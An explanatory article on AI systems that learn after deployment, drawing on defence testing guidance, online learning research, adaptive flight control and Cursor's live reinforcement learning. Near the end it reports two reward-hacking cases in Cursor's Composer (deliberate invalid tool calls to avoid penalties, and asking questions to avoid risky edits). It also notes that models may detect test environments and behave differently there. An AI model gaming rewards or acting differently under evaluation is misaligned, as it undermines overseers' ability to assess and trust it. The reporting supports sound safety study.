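# Dynamic learning in deployed autonomous systems: its relation to recursive self-improvement and why one round of testing cannot certify it

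## What dynamic learning means

Dynamic learning is learning that changes a system's own behaviour while the system is in use. The term appears in the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government teams that test military machines able to act without continuous human control, such as uncrewed ground vehicles and aircraft. In one sentence, the guidebook describes recursive self-improvement, in which a system's gains also make it better at producing further gains, as a long-term goal of systems that use AI, calls it "dynamic learning", and gives online machine learning as a synonym. The glossary has entries for online and offline learning but none for dynamic learning or recursive self-improvement, so that sentence has to serve as the definition. This definition is loose because a system can learn from every new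 piece of data without becoming any better at learning.

According to the Department of Defense, a system that can modify its algorithm while deployed is difficult to test for two reasons. Testers have to examine how well the system adapts in operation, as well as how well it performs during the test. And because its capabilities change as the algorithm adapts, test results give only a snapshot of its performance and trustworthiness. Solving one problem would not solve the other. For example, a team that could reliably grade how a vehicle adapts would still have performance figures that go out of date.

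The guidebook's example is an autonomous vehicle that gets stuck on downed tree branches. Its decision component, which picks a course of action, adapts, and the vehicle avoids brown surfaces from then on. The change may be barely perceptible, but testers would still have to judge whether it was appropriate and determine how it affects the vehicle's missions on other brown ground.

In the wood where the vehicle got stuck, the adaptation makes sense, because most brown things lying across the path are branches and a detour does little harm. On a dirt road or dry grassland, the ground the vehicle ought to drive on is itself brown, so avoiding brown means taking a longer route or finding none. The adaptation is also too narrow, because a dead branch that has lost its bark is grey and the vehicle will still drive into it. The tangle of wood trapped the vehicle and only happened to be brown, but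 the vehicle cannot tell from a single bad experience whether the tangle or the colour mattered.

### Parameters, training and freezing

In machine learning, developers set up a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, instead of writing out the procedure for a task. A learning algorithm adjusts the parameters over a large set of examples until the outputs are good. The function with its numbers filled in is the model. In a neural network, the parameters are chiefly weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, explains that each weight controls how strongly one unit of the network influences another. Training starts from random values and usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly measures the error and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.

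Suppose, as a heavy simplification, that the vehicle's model has just two parameters, the numbers 2 and 0 in this formula:

penalty = 2 × roughness + 0 × brownness

The vehicle takes whichever surface has the lower penalty. A dirt track with roughness 1 and brownness 1 scores 2. A field of grey rubble with roughness 2 and brownness 0 scores 4, so the vehicle takes the track. After the mishap with the branches, an update raises the second parameter from 0 to 3. The track now scores 5 and the rubble still scores 4, so the vehicle takes the rubble.

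Real models have no such number to inspect. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a companion volume, reports that computer-vision models can have up to hundreds of millions of parameters and some language models have billions. Those parameters generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. A tester who inspected the real vehicle's model would see many slightly different numbers, none of them labelled "brown".

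Developers normally finish training a model before anyone uses it. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing fixes the model's learned parameters at their current values until the next release, so evaluators can assume that the model they examine is the model people will use. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on language models that update their own weights, lists what a released model collects over its life: a benchmark report, a review by people who try to make it misbehave, integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off. Each of these refers to one specific set of stored numbers, the paper's starting point, and so relies on those numbers staying the same.

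A frozen model can also be deployed without its learning algorithm. The Department of Defense notes in the companion volume that the algorithm's settings, known as hyperparameters, are not part of the deployed model. A vehicle that learns in use has to carry its learning algorithm and settings, or keep a link to a computer that runs them. Testers then also have to examine the update rule, the procedure that turns new experience into a change in the system.

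Here $\theta_0$ is the version that the testers examined, and $\theta_t$ is the version after $t$ updates. Theta usually denotes a model's parameters, but here it also includes any other parts of the system that learning can alter. With a frozen system, people use $\theta_0$ until the next release, whereas a system that learns in use gives them $\theta_1$, then $\theta_2$, and so on. The subscript counts updates, not time, so a vehicle in storage can stay at $\theta_0$ for a year while a busy one reaches $\theta_1$ on its first morning. Two vehicles that leave the same factory with the same $\theta_0$ can differ as soon as one of them updates after encountering a fallen branch.

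### What can change after deployment

Dynamic learning can change more than a system's parameters. When branches stop the vehicle, as in the earlier example, it could respond in any of the ways below, some of which are much harder to undo than others.

| What changes | What it might look like in the vehicle | How easily people can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | The vehicle records the blocked track on its map | Easily: delete the record |
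| Parameters | The weights shift so that brown ground scores worse | Restoring a saved copy is easy but discards everything learned since; removing this one lesson is hard |
| Program code | The system rewrites the routine that plans a way round obstacles | Fairly easily, if the old file survives: people can read the change and put the old text back |
| The update rule | The system changes how strongly one bad experience alters its weights | With most difficulty: restoring the old rule leaves in place every change made under the new one |

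Stored memory is already common. Transformer points out that when a chatbot seems to remember a returning user, it has looked up the details in a separate database, and its weights have not changed. A harmful stored document can be deleted, but removing a harmful pattern from the weights means altering the parameters themselves, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

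That contrast is a little too stark, because much depends on where the new values are stored. Low-rank adaptation, a popular way of customising a model, adds small trainable layers to a frozen base, and removing them restores the base model. Saved copies of earlier versions also make it possible to undo changes. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets binding procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, requires test organisations to support monitoring and control of fielded systems, including the ability to revert to earlier versions or safer modes. For the vehicle, this would mean returning to $\theta_0$ or a later saved version. It would lose the brown-surface habit, along with anything useful it had learned since that version was saved.

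The examples of systems that change their own program code come from research. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) names one, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in May 2025.

A change to the update rule is harder to illustrate, but an experiment by Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, comes fairly close. They gave an open 27-billion-parameter language model access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems and a programming workspace in which they had blocked gradients and every standard training method. The model wrote new values into its weights, compared its answers with and without each edit, and submitted the edit or withdrew it. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had not seen. In a series of eight sessions,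 the model submitted an edit in three and withdrew in the other five. A 9-billion-parameter model from the same family submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

In this set-up the model's own reasoning serves as the update rule, so a better model might in principle edit itself better. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, however, each session starts from the original weights, so no edited model went on to edit itself, and the gains do not accumulate across sessions. The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November 2026. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can change its parameters without conventional training, at least in this one model family, but rather weak evidence about update rules that change themselves.

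### Learning in use and periodic retraining

Frozen systems also change, but only when developers release a new version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates how this differs from learning in use with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Usually, people would work with the same CodeBot for months while the developers collected feedback, then trained, evaluated and released a second version. If CodeBot learns in use, its weights shift whenever someone accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, and after six months they are no longer the weights the evaluators tested. In the notation above, retraining produces a new $\theta_0$ that developers can test before release, whereas learning in use produces $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and so on while people are already relying on the system.

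Whether a system is frozen or learns dynamically depends on when it is trained, not how often. A model retrained every night is still frozen if it is tested each morning before release, whereas a vehicle that adapts in the field is not, even if it does so only once a year. Testers therefore need to know when training happens. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual requires test plans to make clear when, how and how often models are trained, including any training during the test itself. The manual does not yet cover reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) or generative AI, for which the department considers its test procedures too immature.

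Online learning and continual learning are two further terms that are common in this field and easily confused. In online learning, the model updates step by step as each new piece of data arrives, rather than in one training run beforehand. The guidebook's glossary describes systems that "learn and continue to learn on dynamic inputs in real time". Continual learning means learning new things over a long period while keeping what was learned before, which is difficult for neural networks because new training tends to overwrite old abilities. A spam filter that updates on every message but gets worse at recognizing last year's spam is learning online but doing poorly at continual learning. A laboratory that adds one language at a time to a translation model, in scheduled training runs, is doing continual learning, but the deployed product does not change between releases.

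Researchers disagree about whether stored memory counts as learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves "continual learning" for changes to the weights. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) instead says a system learns during deployment if information from use persists in it and influences later behaviour, whether through updated parameters or another state the system can write to. By that definition, a chatbot has learned a detail from a conversation if it saves the detail for use next month, but not if it uses the detail only within that conversation. The subtitle of *Learning on the Job* (2026) likewise applies "continual learning" to "frozen-weights agents", which would be a contradiction under the Oxford Martin definition.

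The broader usage is safer for testing, because a vehicle with a new entry on its map may take a different road even though its weights have not changed. A system with frozen parameters can therefore still show dynamic learning through its memory.

### How common it is

Most deployed systems, including most large language models, still keep their parameters fixed between releases. In September 2025 the Department of Defense described the challenges of dynamic learning as "not yet widespread". In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models, the most capable ones available. A paper by Fan and colleagues dated 19 November 2026 still starts from the premise that a language model "is trained once and frozen". These are statements by informed observers, and nobody has counted the systems in use. Developers disclose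 little about how often they update their models, so users cannot easily tell whether a model has changed from one day to the next.

Researchers are already working to change this. On 27 October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research published a post on what they call a sleep framework, in which a language model periodically stops taking input while a training procedure transfers recent information from short-term memory components into lasting parameters. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats the method as something that might ship one day, and notes that it works within a fixed architecture and under training rules set by people. Robotics work at New York University is closer to the guidebook's vehicle. The NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) reports that Ying Wang and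 colleagues developed a way for a robot's world model, a learned model of how the robot's actions affect its surroundings, to respond during planning to conditions that differ from its training, such as new lighting or an object that weighs less than expected.

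## Why learning after deployment is a long-term goal

A system that stays fixed after deployment is easier to test than one that keeps changing, so people who want it to keep learning must expect a valuable benefit, which depends on the system. Factory operators want predictions that stay accurate as their machines age, and armies want vehicles whose behavior an enemy cannot predict.

### A world that changes after training

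A model learns from past data, and the conditions that produced the data may not last. Chip factories, for example, often estimate the quality of a silicon wafer from sensor readings instead of measuring every wafer, a practice called virtual metrology. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) lists the reasons these estimates become outdated: equipment ages gradually, while maintenance, process adjustments and drifting sensor calibration can change the data abruptly.

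Let $x$ be the sensor readings and $y$ the target value the model predicts. Covariate shift is a change in $p(x)$, the distribution of the readings, so that the model receives inputs that were rare in training. Label shift is a change in $p(y)$, the distribution of the target values. In the paper's factory data, most of the target values moved from the lower end of the range to the higher end over several months. A model trained only on the early months would tend to predict values that are too low.

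Bosch, the German engineering company, has a related problem in predictive maintenance (forecasting when machines will need attention). It keeps introducing new product configurations while older ones stay in production. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied maintenance data covering 25 configurations over five years. Training a model further on the newest configuration can make it worse on the older ones. Industrial machines often generate too much sensor data to solve this by keeping all of it and retraining on everything.

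Feuerriegel combined continual learning with robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that still work when the predictions are somewhat wrong. The baselines included simple further training on new data, methods for adapting a model to a new setting, online learning, and a separate model for each configuration. Continual learning predicted better and cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the baselines.

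That is a large saving, but the study compares learning methods and does not test autonomous control. The predictions help people make maintenance decisions, and an engineer could examine each updated model before the factory relied on it. The baselines that did worse included online learning methods, so updating on new data was apparently not enough without a way to preserve what the model had already learned.

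### Gaps in training and adaptive enemies

Training data would leave gaps even if the world never changed. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense estimates that the factors an autonomous system may face, including weather, terrain, background clutter, threats and friendly forces, could easily combine into billions or trillions of conditions. Simulating one billion combinations at one per second would take about 32 years. A trained model handles most new combinations because they resemble old ones, but it can fail on the few that do not.

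Operators of older equipment could adapt how they used it. Engineers designed the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, to destroy static targets, but when operators needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out techniques for doing so with the same bomb. The Department of Defense points out that autonomous systems will not always have an operator to do this. One of its examples is a ground vehicle built for well-marked American roads that has to work in the United Kingdom. A human driver would soon get used to driving on the left. A frozen vehicle would need a new version, though developers could prepare one in advance because they know about this difference. Learning in use is more useful when nobody foresaw the change.

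Enemies create such changes on purpose. The department's specifically military argument is that trustworthy systems with dynamic learning could have a significant advantage over static ones, whose responses to enemy actions are predictable. Suppose the vehicle from the earlier example always drives round fallen branches. An enemy who notices this can block one road with branches and wait beside the other. A static vehicle could be made less predictable by choosing its detours at random, but a vehicle that learned could work out that branches in this valley now tend to mean an ambush. However, an enemy who knows that the vehicle learns may try to teach it something false. The department says only that learning systems "could" have the advantage, and it offers no trial results.

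Retraining at headquarters may come too late for a deployed vehicle, or never reach it, because developers need data from the field and the vehicle needs a connection to receive the new version. The guidebook describes a surveillance aircraft that was designed to navigate by GPS in a low-intensity conflict but has to operate where GPS is unavailable. If the enemy also jams its data link, the aircraft will have to rely on what it has on board until it lands.

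### DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines

The US military has paid for research on this problem since 2017, when the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a four-year programme called Lifelong Learning Machines. Its manager, Hava Siegelmann, said that extending a machine-learning system to a new kind of situation meant taking it out of service and retraining it, an approach she called "just not scalable". The announcement, carried by the electronics trade site I-Connect007, gives the example of driverless cars, which might become safer by learning from accidents and blind spots that their programmers had not anticipated.

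One part of the programme was to develop systems that apply past experience to new situations, along with ways to monitor them, limit how far they can adapt and intervene when necessary. The other part was to study how living things learn and whether machines could use the same principles. From the beginning, DARPA wanted the systems to improve within predetermined limits that they could not override.

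HRL Laboratories, one of the contractors, worked on its system from June 2018 to May 2022. *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)* (Pilly, 2022) describes nine components, several modelled on biological processes, such as the way sleep stabilises memories. The team combined them into one system and tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, where it had to adapt to different weather, to vehicles that handled differently, and to driving in the opposite lane as well as the correct one. The last of these is close to the guidebook's problem with British roads.

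The HRL system performed about 25% better than conventional single-task models and learned about 7.5 times as efficiently. Forward transfer, the help that earlier learning gives with a new task, improved about 3.5-fold. Pilly reports that these results exceeded the programme's key targets. They are encouraging, but they come from a contractor's report on its own system, tested in a simulator that contains only the surprises someone programmed into it. They do not show whether the system would adapt safely on a real road or how well the programme's other teams did.

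### The dispute over language models

The usual complaint about language models is that corrections do not last. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes trying to use them to produce his podcast. When he rewrites a bad paragraph and shows it to the model, its suggestions for the next one improve, but by the end of the session it has lost what it learned about his taste. His human editors, by contrast, have become very good by noticing small things over time.

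Patel compares the situation to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who has to play from those instructions alone. Patel thinks no instructions, however good, would produce a saxophonist.

He therefore calls the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck. He thought that if AI progress stopped altogether in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He expected the models' value to jump suddenly once they could learn this way, because copies doing different jobs could pool what they had learned.

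Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about the bottleneck, according to Transformer. In his interview with Patel in November 2025, he also said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Poor generalization is a separate problem, and perhaps a more serious one for learning in use. The vehicle that came to avoid brown surfaces, for example, retained what it had learned, but it had generalized incorrectly.

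Two people at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were more optimistic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in the summer of 2025 that some evidence suggested continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. In December 2025, Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would "probably" be solved in a satisfying way in 2026, though the publication Transformer quotes him without the "probably". Both men may have known of unpublished work, but they also had a commercial interest in optimism.

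By early December 2026 the forecast does not seem to have come true, at least if solving the problem means models that keep updating their weights to learn as people use them. Google's sleep framework was still research, and developers still delivered improvements through new releases. Zvi Mowshowitz lists Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol among the new models of mid-November in *AI #195* (2026), and in *AI #197* (2026) he calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model in early December. A numbered release does not prove that the weights stay fixed until the next one. But Patel is probably right that laboratories have good reason to release any advance quickly, even in a broken early version, so an unadvertised solution would be surprising.

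Douglas did not define "satisfying", however, and some observers think written notes and long inputs already achieve much of what learning after deployment would. *Perspectives on continual learning*, which reports a small survey of AI safety researchers and collects forecasts from others, cites an example from the policy analyst Dean Ball. In February 2026 he described how Claude Opus 4.6 looked through his older projects, found a data-processing problem from two months before and planned around it. He saw this as a kind of learning on the job, even though the model's weights had not changed.

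The survey found little agreement. Five of the seven people who answered the question saw a less than 50% chance that continual-learning agents would be widespread within three years. But four of six thought it more likely than not that the first AI able to do most jobs, or most paid work, would be such an agent. The survey had few respondents and its organisers call it "fairly low-effort", so the results are mainly evidence that the question is unsettled.

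### Retraining and memory as substitutes

Much of the benefit may be available without letting the weights change while the system is in use. The simplest substitute is to retrain more often. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a system that predicts how fast computing jobs will run on different hardware. Every night it retrains on the last 30 days of data, about 750,000 job attempts, and holds back the most recent day to measure accuracy. Each run produces a stored version that cannot change, and a pointer sets which version the rest of the system uses. The model is never more than about a day out of date, and engineers can still identify exactly which version was running.

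Factories can do something similar with control models. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a weekly check that starts retraining when performance falls too far, equipment changes or enough new data has accumulated. The process then compares several candidate models on past data and advances only the best. This handles seasonal changes and worn machinery, provided a week's delay does little harm.

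Mowshowitz also argues that, because a better base large language model arrives every few months, anyone who has trained a company's accumulated experience into the weights of the old one must repeat the work or stay a model behind. A new model can immediately use notes kept in a separate file.

Such notes can also be easy to check. In *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026), only a page of written guidance for a forecasting model changes. Guidance developed on data from 2024 still helped with commodities and currencies in 2025–26 but failed on internet search trends after their pattern changed. Four rounds of revision repaired the search forecasts but made the others slightly worse, so the researchers proposed using the new guidance only for search trends. A reviewer could compare the old and new guidance line by line and see which rules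 had disappeared. But a tester who had approved the original guidance would need to test again, even though no parameter had changed.

Patel doubts that notes can hold enough of what a system learns. He reports that Claude Code, a programming assistant that summarises long sessions to save space, often undid an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it. *When Memories Get Good* is more hopeful, and suggests that developers could train models to write better notes by rewarding notes that help with later tasks. This might well fix the programming case, where the problem was a missing sentence, but it would help less with learning the saxophone, which is hard to teach through written notes.

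Sometimes it is better to change nothing. *Work Agents* (2026) points out that a new forecasting method may alter a budget estimate that another team has already used, and that a stable procedure can be more productive than continual improvement. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) compares maintaining only the software around a model with also training the model. Training adds computing costs and may make the model worse at something, and the maintenance, monitoring and renewed testing are still needed. Training is worthwhile only if the work recurs often enough and the failures have enough in common.

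These substitutes work much better for some purposes than for others. Nightly retraining would suit most factories, and good notes may be enough for many office workers. Neither helps much when a vehicle is out of radio contact and its enemy changed tactics an hour ago, unless the vehicle's notes can capture the new tactic and its frozen model can act on them. The case for changing weights during use is therefore narrower than Patel suggests, but it is hard to dismiss in the military setting that concerns the Department of Defense.

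### Why it remains a long-term goal

One technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training. Researchers disagree about how serious it still is. Transformer reports that it remains a problem in modern language models and may be worse in larger ones. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that size and broad initial training have reduced it substantially. Developers already train language models in several different stages, which would not work if each stage erased the one before. This is a good argument about training in the laboratory, where developers choose the data and can check the result, but it is less reassuring about a vehicle that has to learn from whatever it encounters.

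According to the same essay, language models have a greater weakness in cumulative learning, where each thing learned makes the next easier to learn. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns another quickly, while language models get less help from their past training than the amount of it would suggest. Updating weights frequently, or differently for each user, is also expensive and technically awkward.

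Learning after deployment is also difficult because feedback is less clear in the real world than in a game. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that Google was exploring whether models could keep learning "out in the wild" after training, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*. DeepMind's AlphaZero had taught itself chess and Go, but he called the real world far messier than a game. A chess program can check whether a move is legal and who won, but a vehicle that reaches its destination by a long detour has no such clear way to tell whether the detour was wise.

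Other obstacles concern assurance, the grounds for trusting the system, and would remain even with better learning methods. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote talk, says that many current methods of evaluating models and shaping their behaviour assume one static model. *Transformer* describes keeping models frozen as a good thing for now, because malicious users could easily teach racism to a chatbot that updated on all its feedback. One respondent in *Perspectives on continual learning* thinks laboratories have held back for this reason, since they cannot know what users will write and so cannot control what the model becomes.

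Regulators have been reluctant for similar reasons. Technical progress could make their problem harder, because a system that learns faster can move further from the tested version between inspections. The Department of Defense sees a risk that inadequate testing could put an untrustworthy learning system into the field, and a risk that overly burdensome testing could delay a useful one, leaving troops with a static system that an enemy can exploit.

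## How a deployed system updates itself

A system that learns in use repeats five steps. It observes, derives a feedback signal that measures its performance, computes a change to itself, accepts or rejects that change, and acts. The action leads to new observations, which begin the next cycle.

When branches trap the vehicle from the earlier example, its camera records a brown surface, and its wheel sensors show the wheels turning while the vehicle does not move. The software counts this as a failure, and the learning algorithm raises the brownness parameter. If no check blocks the change, the vehicle steers around the next brown patch.

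In symbols, the loop is

$$\theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, D_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the current version, $D_t$ is the new data, including the feedback signal, and $U$ is the update rule. Here $U$ includes the decision to admit a change, so a rejected change leaves $\theta_{t+1}$ equal to $\theta_t$. Many systems have no such check, and every change they compute takes effect.

The data also depend on the system's own behaviour. Once the vehicle avoids brown surfaces, it stops driving on brown dirt roads, so it does not collect the data that would show they are safe and correct its mistake.

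Feedback errors do more damage in a learning system than in a frozen one. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey the safety of systems that predict the results of their own actions. They divide a similar loop into six stages and warn that errors, including those in feedback, can persist through updates. A faulty wheel sensor might make a frozen vehicle abandon one good road, but it could change how a learning vehicle judges every road of that kind.

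### Following a moving target

The simplest learning system has one parameter, an estimate of a quantity that slowly changes. Suppose the vehicle estimates how much its wheels slip, and the true value rises by 0.01 at each step as the tyres wear. Each measurement is right on average but has random noise with a variance of 1, so a typical reading is off by about a hundred times the change in one step. The vehicle corrects its estimate $m_t$ by a fraction $\eta$ of the gap between the new reading $y_t$ and the estimate:

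$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \eta\,(y_t - m_t)$$

If $\eta$ is 0.05, the estimate is 10 and the reading is 11, the new estimate is 10.05.

This estimate is wrong for two reasons. The first is that it lags behind the true value, because the vehicle corrects only part of each gap. The lag stops growing when the average correction per step, $\eta$ times the lag, equals the true value's movement per step, 0.01. The lag is then $0.01/\eta$, or 0.2 here.

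The estimate also jitters, because each correction takes in some of the noise. If $v$ is the variance this causes, each step shrinks the old variance to $(1-\eta)^2 v$ and adds $\eta^2$. The two effects balance when $v = \eta/(2-\eta)$. Adding the squared lag gives the steady mean squared error:

$$\left(\frac{0.01}{\eta}\right)^2 + \frac{\eta}{2-\eta}$$

At $\eta = 0.05$ this is 0.040 + 0.026, or about 0.066. A frozen estimate that starts out correct has a squared error of $(0.01t)^2$ after $t$ steps, which passes 0.066 after about 26 steps and reaches 1 after 100. If both estimates start out correct, though, the frozen one has the smaller expected error for the first 19 steps. If the tyres never wore, the frozen estimate would stay correct, while noise would keep moving the learning one away from the true value.

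A larger $\eta$ follows the change more closely but also follows the noise more closely:

| Fraction corrected, $\eta$ | Squared error from lag | Squared error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.005 | 1.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.066 |
| 0.072 | 0.019 | 0.037 | 0.057 |
| 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.111 | 0.114 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The best value of $\eta$ is about 0.072, but only for this amount of noise and this rate of wear. If the vehicle moved onto gravel and the tyres began to wear ten times as fast, a learner with $\eta = 0.05$ would end up with a squared error of about 4. Engineers have to choose $\eta$, or a rule for changing it, before they know how fast conditions will change.

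No choice of $\eta$ removes a systematic error. If the sensor always reads 1 too high, the estimate ends up 1 higher than it otherwise would. At $\eta = 0.05$, the estimate absorbs half of that bias within 14 steps, and a larger $\eta$ only speeds this up. The source of the feedback therefore matters a great deal for any learning system.

### Adaptive flight control

The oldest design considered here comes from aircraft. A conventional flight controller multiplies the pilot's command by a gain, a number that engineers choose in advance for each range of speed and altitude. An adaptive controller changes the gain in flight. A common version, model reference adaptive control, compares the aircraft's motion with a reference model, a formula for how the aircraft should respond.

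Here is a heavily simplified case. The pilot commands a roll rate $r$, the controller multiplies it by the gain $k$, and the control surfaces act on the result with effectiveness $b$. The actual roll rate $p$ and the reference roll rate $p_m$ then change as follows:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -p + b\,k\,r \qquad\qquad \frac{dp_m}{dt} = -p_m + r$$

With $b = 1$ and $k = 1$ the two match. Now suppose damage cuts the effectiveness to 0.5. The controller cannot measure $b$, but it can measure the error $e = p - p_m$, and it changes the gain by the adaptation law

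$$\frac{dk}{dt} = -\gamma\,e\,r$$

where $\gamma$ sets the speed of learning. If the pilot commands a positive roll rate and the aircraft responds too weakly, $e$ is negative and the gain rises. If the pilot commands nothing, the gain stays where it is.

Without adaptation, a pilot who holds $r$ at 1 would see the roll rate fall from 1 to 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and time in seconds, the roll rate dips to 0.63 after two seconds and recovers to 0.97 after ten, as the gain approaches 2, the value now required. With $\gamma = 10$, the roll rate falls only to 0.84, but the gain overshoots to about 2.5 and oscillates before it settles. This happens even without noise, because the aircraft takes time to respond to each change of gain.

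This law comes with a proof. Consider the quantity

$$V = \frac{e^2}{2} + \frac{b}{2\gamma}\left(k - \frac{1}{b}\right)^2$$

which combines the error in the roll rate with the error in the gain. Substituting the equations above gives $dV/dt = -e^2$, so $V$ can never increase, and the errors cannot grow without limit. Few learning systems have a guarantee this strong.

But the proof applies only if the aircraft behaves as the equations describe. If damage reverses a control, so that $b$ is negative, the law moves the gain in the wrong direction. If a control surface has reached its stop, the error remains and the gain keeps rising without reducing it.

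The feedback signal is the difference between a gyroscope reading and the reference model's output, so an error in either can make the controller adapt wrongly. If the gyroscope reads 0.1 too high while the pilot holds $r$ at 1, the feedback signal is zero when the true roll rate is 0.9, and the controller will lower the gain of an undamaged aircraft from 1 to 0.9.

In this design only a few gains change, usually many times a second. Engineers can restore their original values instantly, but if the aircraft is damaged, the pilot then loses the controller's compensation for the damage. Adaptive controllers have flown on research aircraft since the X-15, a rocket plane that crashed in 1967 with such a controller on board.

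### Learning from live users

Anysphere has run a much larger loop on the customers of its code editor, Cursor. The editor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Anysphere has a very large record of which suggestions people accept and reject.

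Cursor could have trained a separate filter to block weak suggestions, as GitHub's Copilot apparently did in 2022. It chose to change the model itself through reinforcement learning. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

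$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore maximizes its reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on factors such as the suggestion's size.

The update uses a policy gradient. A policy $\pi(a \mid s, \theta)$ gives the probability of each action $a$, such as a particular suggestion, in a situation $s$. Cursor estimates how the average reward $J$ would change with the parameters from the formula

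$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s, \theta)\, R(s,a)\right]$$

and moves the parameters in that direction. Actions that earned a positive reward become more likely, and actions that earned a negative one become less likely.

This formula holds only if the actions came from the version that Cursor is now updating. After each update, the old data come from the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new one to collect new data. Releasing a version and gathering data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

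The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model was apparently no more helpful in total, but it interrupted people with fewer bad suggestions, as Cursor wanted.

A click or keystroke is only indirect evidence of what a programmer thinks. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open version of the Tab loop, built on the coding tool Continue. The system records a rejection if the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within 10 seconds. If someone reads a long suggestion for 11 seconds and then accepts it, the system has already recorded a rejection. Before a new model goes into full production, RLinf adds an A/B test that compares its acceptance rate with the old model's.

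In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor described the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They report that each cycle collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through its evaluation suites and releases it if they show no significant regression. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

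One of those suites is CursorBench, which according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* aims to simulate the short instructions and harder problems of real programming work. But Federico Cassano, a researcher at Cursor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell that it is running in a fake environment, and behaves differently there. He was talking about training, but this behavior could also make a check before release less reliable.

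Cursor tests each version of Composer and keeps its weights fixed while people use it, so Composer is strictly a frozen model that Cursor retrains several times a day. It still belongs here because each version's behaviour supplies the data for the next, and because Cursor replaces each version after five hours, which leaves almost no time for anyone outside the company to test it.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the company that makes the product reported them without sample sizes or margins of error. But they were measured in real work, and most research on learning in use lacks such measurements.

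The same post describes two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a better reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In one, Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as one that reads a file or runs a command. These examples never earned a negative reward, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success earned 1, failure −1 and a discarded example 0. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt would have an expected reward of −0.4, so an invalid call would be better. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

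The other case was harder to spot because people want a model to ask questions when an instruction is unclear. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the rate of editing would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

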